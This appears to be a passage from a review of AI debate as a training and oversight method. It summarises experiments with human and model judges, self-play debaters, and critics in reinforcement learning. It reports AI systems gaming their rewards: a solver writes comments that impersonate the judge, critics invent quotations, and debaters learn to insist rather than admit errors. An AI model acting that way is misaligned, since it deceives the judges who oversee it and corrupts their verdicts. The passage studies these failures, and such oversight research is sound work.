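Suppose a debater is defending 560 in the gem puzzle, and its opponent points out that the puzzle subtracts 35 only once. The debater can insist on its sum or admit the mistake, and at first it does each half the time. The judge accepts 560 40% of the time when the debater insists and 10% of the time when it admits the mistake. If the debater earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts 560, insisting earns 0.4 on average and admitting earns 0.1, so the overall average is 0.25. Reinforcement learning typically favours responses that earn more than the average, so after enough training this debater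 will hardly ever admit a mistake.

The judge in this example is right most of the time. Insisting only has to work more often than admitting does.

A better judge would stop rewarding the debater for insisting, but would not reward it for admitting its mistake either. If the judge always reread the clause and rejected 560, insisting on 560 and admitting the mistake would both earn 0. But a debater that could choose its side would win with 595 and lose with 560, so it would learn to open with 595. In the 2018 proposal, this is how training is meant to produce honest answers. The model corrects its mistakes between debates, as training changes its opening answers, so it never has to concede during a debate. This works only if good reasons change the judge's mind more often than insistence does.

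### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess claims about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges gave an initial answer, read three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The arguments came either from two copies of GPT-4o debating each other or from a single copy, a format called consultancy.

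| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures compare judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and the second difference could be due to chance. Compared with the judges' first answers, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

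Mainstream judges made beneficial changes in around 15% of sessions in both debate and consultancy, but they made harmful changes in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The second debater therefore helped these judges keep right answers, but didn't help them correct more mistakes. When a lone consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60.5% of the time, and a consultant in training would have earned a reward each time.

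Judges were also less likely to correct wrong answers they had given with high confidence. After debates, they corrected 33.3% of these, compared with 61.5% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence.

Sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so the judges' general beliefs about COVID-19 apparently had little effect on how they assessed these claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether debate can overcome prior beliefs.

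Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment so that prior beliefs would matter more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, the true statement in one pair is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one is that it only encouraged exploratory research. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably accept the false statement. About half of the judges held the false general belief.

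Human judges who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% accuracy to 48.8%, while those who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92). The debate judges started below 50%, which left them plenty of room to improve, and their final accuracy was close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Results from a separate group give more reason to think the effect is real. Its members' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they each read a debate and before they discussed it together.

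Each debater had to keep to one general stance, so the debater defending the false statement about aircraft had to maintain that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This rule gave judges a clear disagreement to settle, but it prevented debaters from conceding. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when a debater admits that its opponent is right.

The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that 74.0% of verdicts with a confidence score of at least 75 out of 100 were right. But if developers rewarded debaters only for confident verdicts, the debaters would learn to make judges confident, whether or not the judges were right.

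### Models as judges

Training takes many thousands of verdicts, so the judge is usually a model. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate, but the results varied. GPT-5.2 improved, as described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models all started above 84%, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had far fewer mistakes to correct than the human judges did.

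To create more mistakes, the researchers told models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than rejecting the arguments.

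Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges, which also had assigned personas. After debates about COVID-19, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Only model judges assessed a further set of claims about the climate. The debaters in the study could cite reference sources. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

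Using several judges can help, especially if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups of people, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Discussion between judges is riskier, at least among copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

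### A right verdict from selective evidence

A judge can give the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater shows that it is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

Suppose the real cause was a design flaw. The opponent has to argue that the bridge is safe, and mentioning the flaw would only strengthen the other side's case. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe but wrongly blames neglect. If the reward depends only on the verdict, training does nothing to discourage this.

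The paper proves a more abstract result about a debate over a long computation. At each step, one debater states the probability that the next result will be 1, and the other may challenge the estimate. The first debater also knows a hidden fact unrelated to the question, and adds a small amount, Δ, to every estimate if the fact is true or subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is small enough, an honest opponent will rarely object, and the first debater wins about as often as it would without these shifts. Over T steps, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit.

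With the paper's settings, a safe Δ is below 1/2,400, so the theorem guarantees substantial disclosure only over millions of steps. A debater that chooses its evidence in ordinary language could presumably convey as much in one sentence. The proofs also concern what the transcript reveals rather than what a judge comes to believe, and the paper includes no experiments with judges. As one remedy, the paper proposes letting the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps would let the opponent detect a steady bias about a tenth the size of the smallest it could detect from a single estimate.

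### Self-play in 2024

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provided early evidence that training debaters can help a judge. They trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. Before the fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were wrong half the time, so training against it would have rewarded almost any consultant.

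At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each. A speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's side. The training used a version of direct preference optimisation that accounts for the gap between the two scores. If the speeches scored 0.70 and 0.60, the model's target probability of preferring the first was σ(7 × 0.10), or about 67%. The ordinary method would have labelled the first speech as better regardless of the size of the gap.

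After Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. When they trained consultants against the same judge, the consultants became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before. Consultants became repetitive, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

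The debaters' replies to each other seem to have made little difference. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for opposite answers from two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches. A judge that largely ignores rebuttals gives debaters little reason to improve them. The debaters also had assigned sides, so training could make them better at arguing but not at choosing answers.

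### Critics that learn to attack everything

Later experiments let the first model choose its answer. In one from 2026, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both a proposer, which solved competition maths problems, and a critic. Llama 3.1 8B judged some of the debates and Qwen judged others. In the short format, the critic spoke once after the proposer. In the long format, the proposer could then reply, and the critic spoke last. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another with rewards from the answer key.

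Proposals became more accurate in every run. With Llama as the judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training with the answer key. With Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because Qwen could already recognise right answers almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack proposals harshly whether or not they contained a mistake. In the long format, it first said that the solution looked correct and then, in its final speech, declared it wrong. This was a tactical change of position rather than a revision, because the critic had no new reason for it and had learned the sequence because it won debates. Agreeing at first probably also left the proposer with no objection to answer while it still had a turn. Llama rejected more and more correct proposals as training went on.

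Proposals could still improve because this kind of training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Although it makes many mistakes, correct proposals still get more reward on average, so training favours them. Training does not encourage the critic to be honest in the same way, because the critic gets more reward for attacking correct proposals than for accepting them.

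These results come from a single random seed, so differences between the formats could be due to chance. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

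In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the rewards instead of a person. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to act as both solver and critic, and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

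Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. It then stayed near that peak as training continued, which is arguably more important than the 2-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for the solver, so slower learning may have caused some of the delay in reward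 hacking.

The critic's behaviour closely matches the loop described at the start of the section. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. For example, the judge might accept a correct solution 95% of the time when the critic confirms it and 85% of the time when the critic quibbles about the wording of the problem. Since the critic is rewarded for each vote against the solution, quibbling would triple its average reward, from 0.05 to 0.15, even though the judge would still usually accept the solution.

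Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. The solver followed them at first but gradually went back to solving the problems correctly, presumably because that was the easier way to win.

Debate prevented reward hacking only when the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, so they limited its speeches to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

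A further experiment suggests that the critic was better at recognising whether a solution was correct than at convincing the judge. It learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for matching an answer key, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn from them.

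Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and refocused it on the mathematics, although the solver's replies were full of bold text and accusations. In the experiment with Qwen, by contrast, the longer format let the critic reverse its position when the solver could no longer respond. One likely reason is that the critic had the last word in the Qwen experiment, whereas the solver had it in the other.

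In the main debate runs, the critic had nothing to gain by agreeing with a correct solution. Some preliminary runs allowed draws, which might have given debaters a reason to agree, but these runs did no better than training without a critic. All of these were research runs, and Kenton and colleagues do not claim that Google trained a released model this way.

### Opponents or partners

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters should compete during training at all. In each round of their mathematical model, a proposer answers a question, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the right answer. They also don't know in advance how the judge will respond to each argument, so they have to learn from the verdicts.

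One of their examples shows how an opponent that gives way can keep a proposer from learning. Applied to the gem puzzle, the proposer picks an answer (560 or 595) and an argument (the clause about emeralds or the point about multiples of 35). If it uses the clause, the judge decides on 595 whatever the opponent says, but if it uses the multiples of 35, the judge sides with the opponent. The proposer starts with a random combination, keeps it after a win and tries another after a loss.

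The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with 560 and the multiples of 35. If the opponent then agrees, the judge accepts 560, and the proposer repeats the mistake in every later round. If the opponent always objects, the proposer fails only 1.5 times on average before it finds the right answer and the right argument.

The opponent may concede because a common way of scoring it doesn't reward objecting. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and the opponent loses every round, so every strategy has the same worst-case score. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided, which makes objecting the best strategy in this example.

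Even with this better scoring, they find a case where opposed debaters can answer wrongly in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters answer wrongly at most once. The case is artificial, because all the questions except one have the same answer and the debaters know this from the start. The opposed debaters' mistakes seem possible only because the definition of optimal play limits a debater's losses in the worst case but allows needless mistakes in easier ones. The cooperating debaters also aim to answer correctly, and developers can't assume this of a model they are trying to oversee.

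Mistakes by the judge can do disproportionate harm, even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the largest number of wrong answers that the best cooperating debaters would give with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the debaters' wrong answers can grow in proportion to k × d. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000. A learner that saw the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, could keep its mistakes much closer to 100. Debaters see only verdicts, so they have less information for working out which verdicts were wrong.

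This is a worst-case result about particular families of judges, so it doesn't refute Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random errors will average out over training. It is still a reason for caution, because human judges were wrong 30% of the time in Rahman and colleagues' study and 42% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study.
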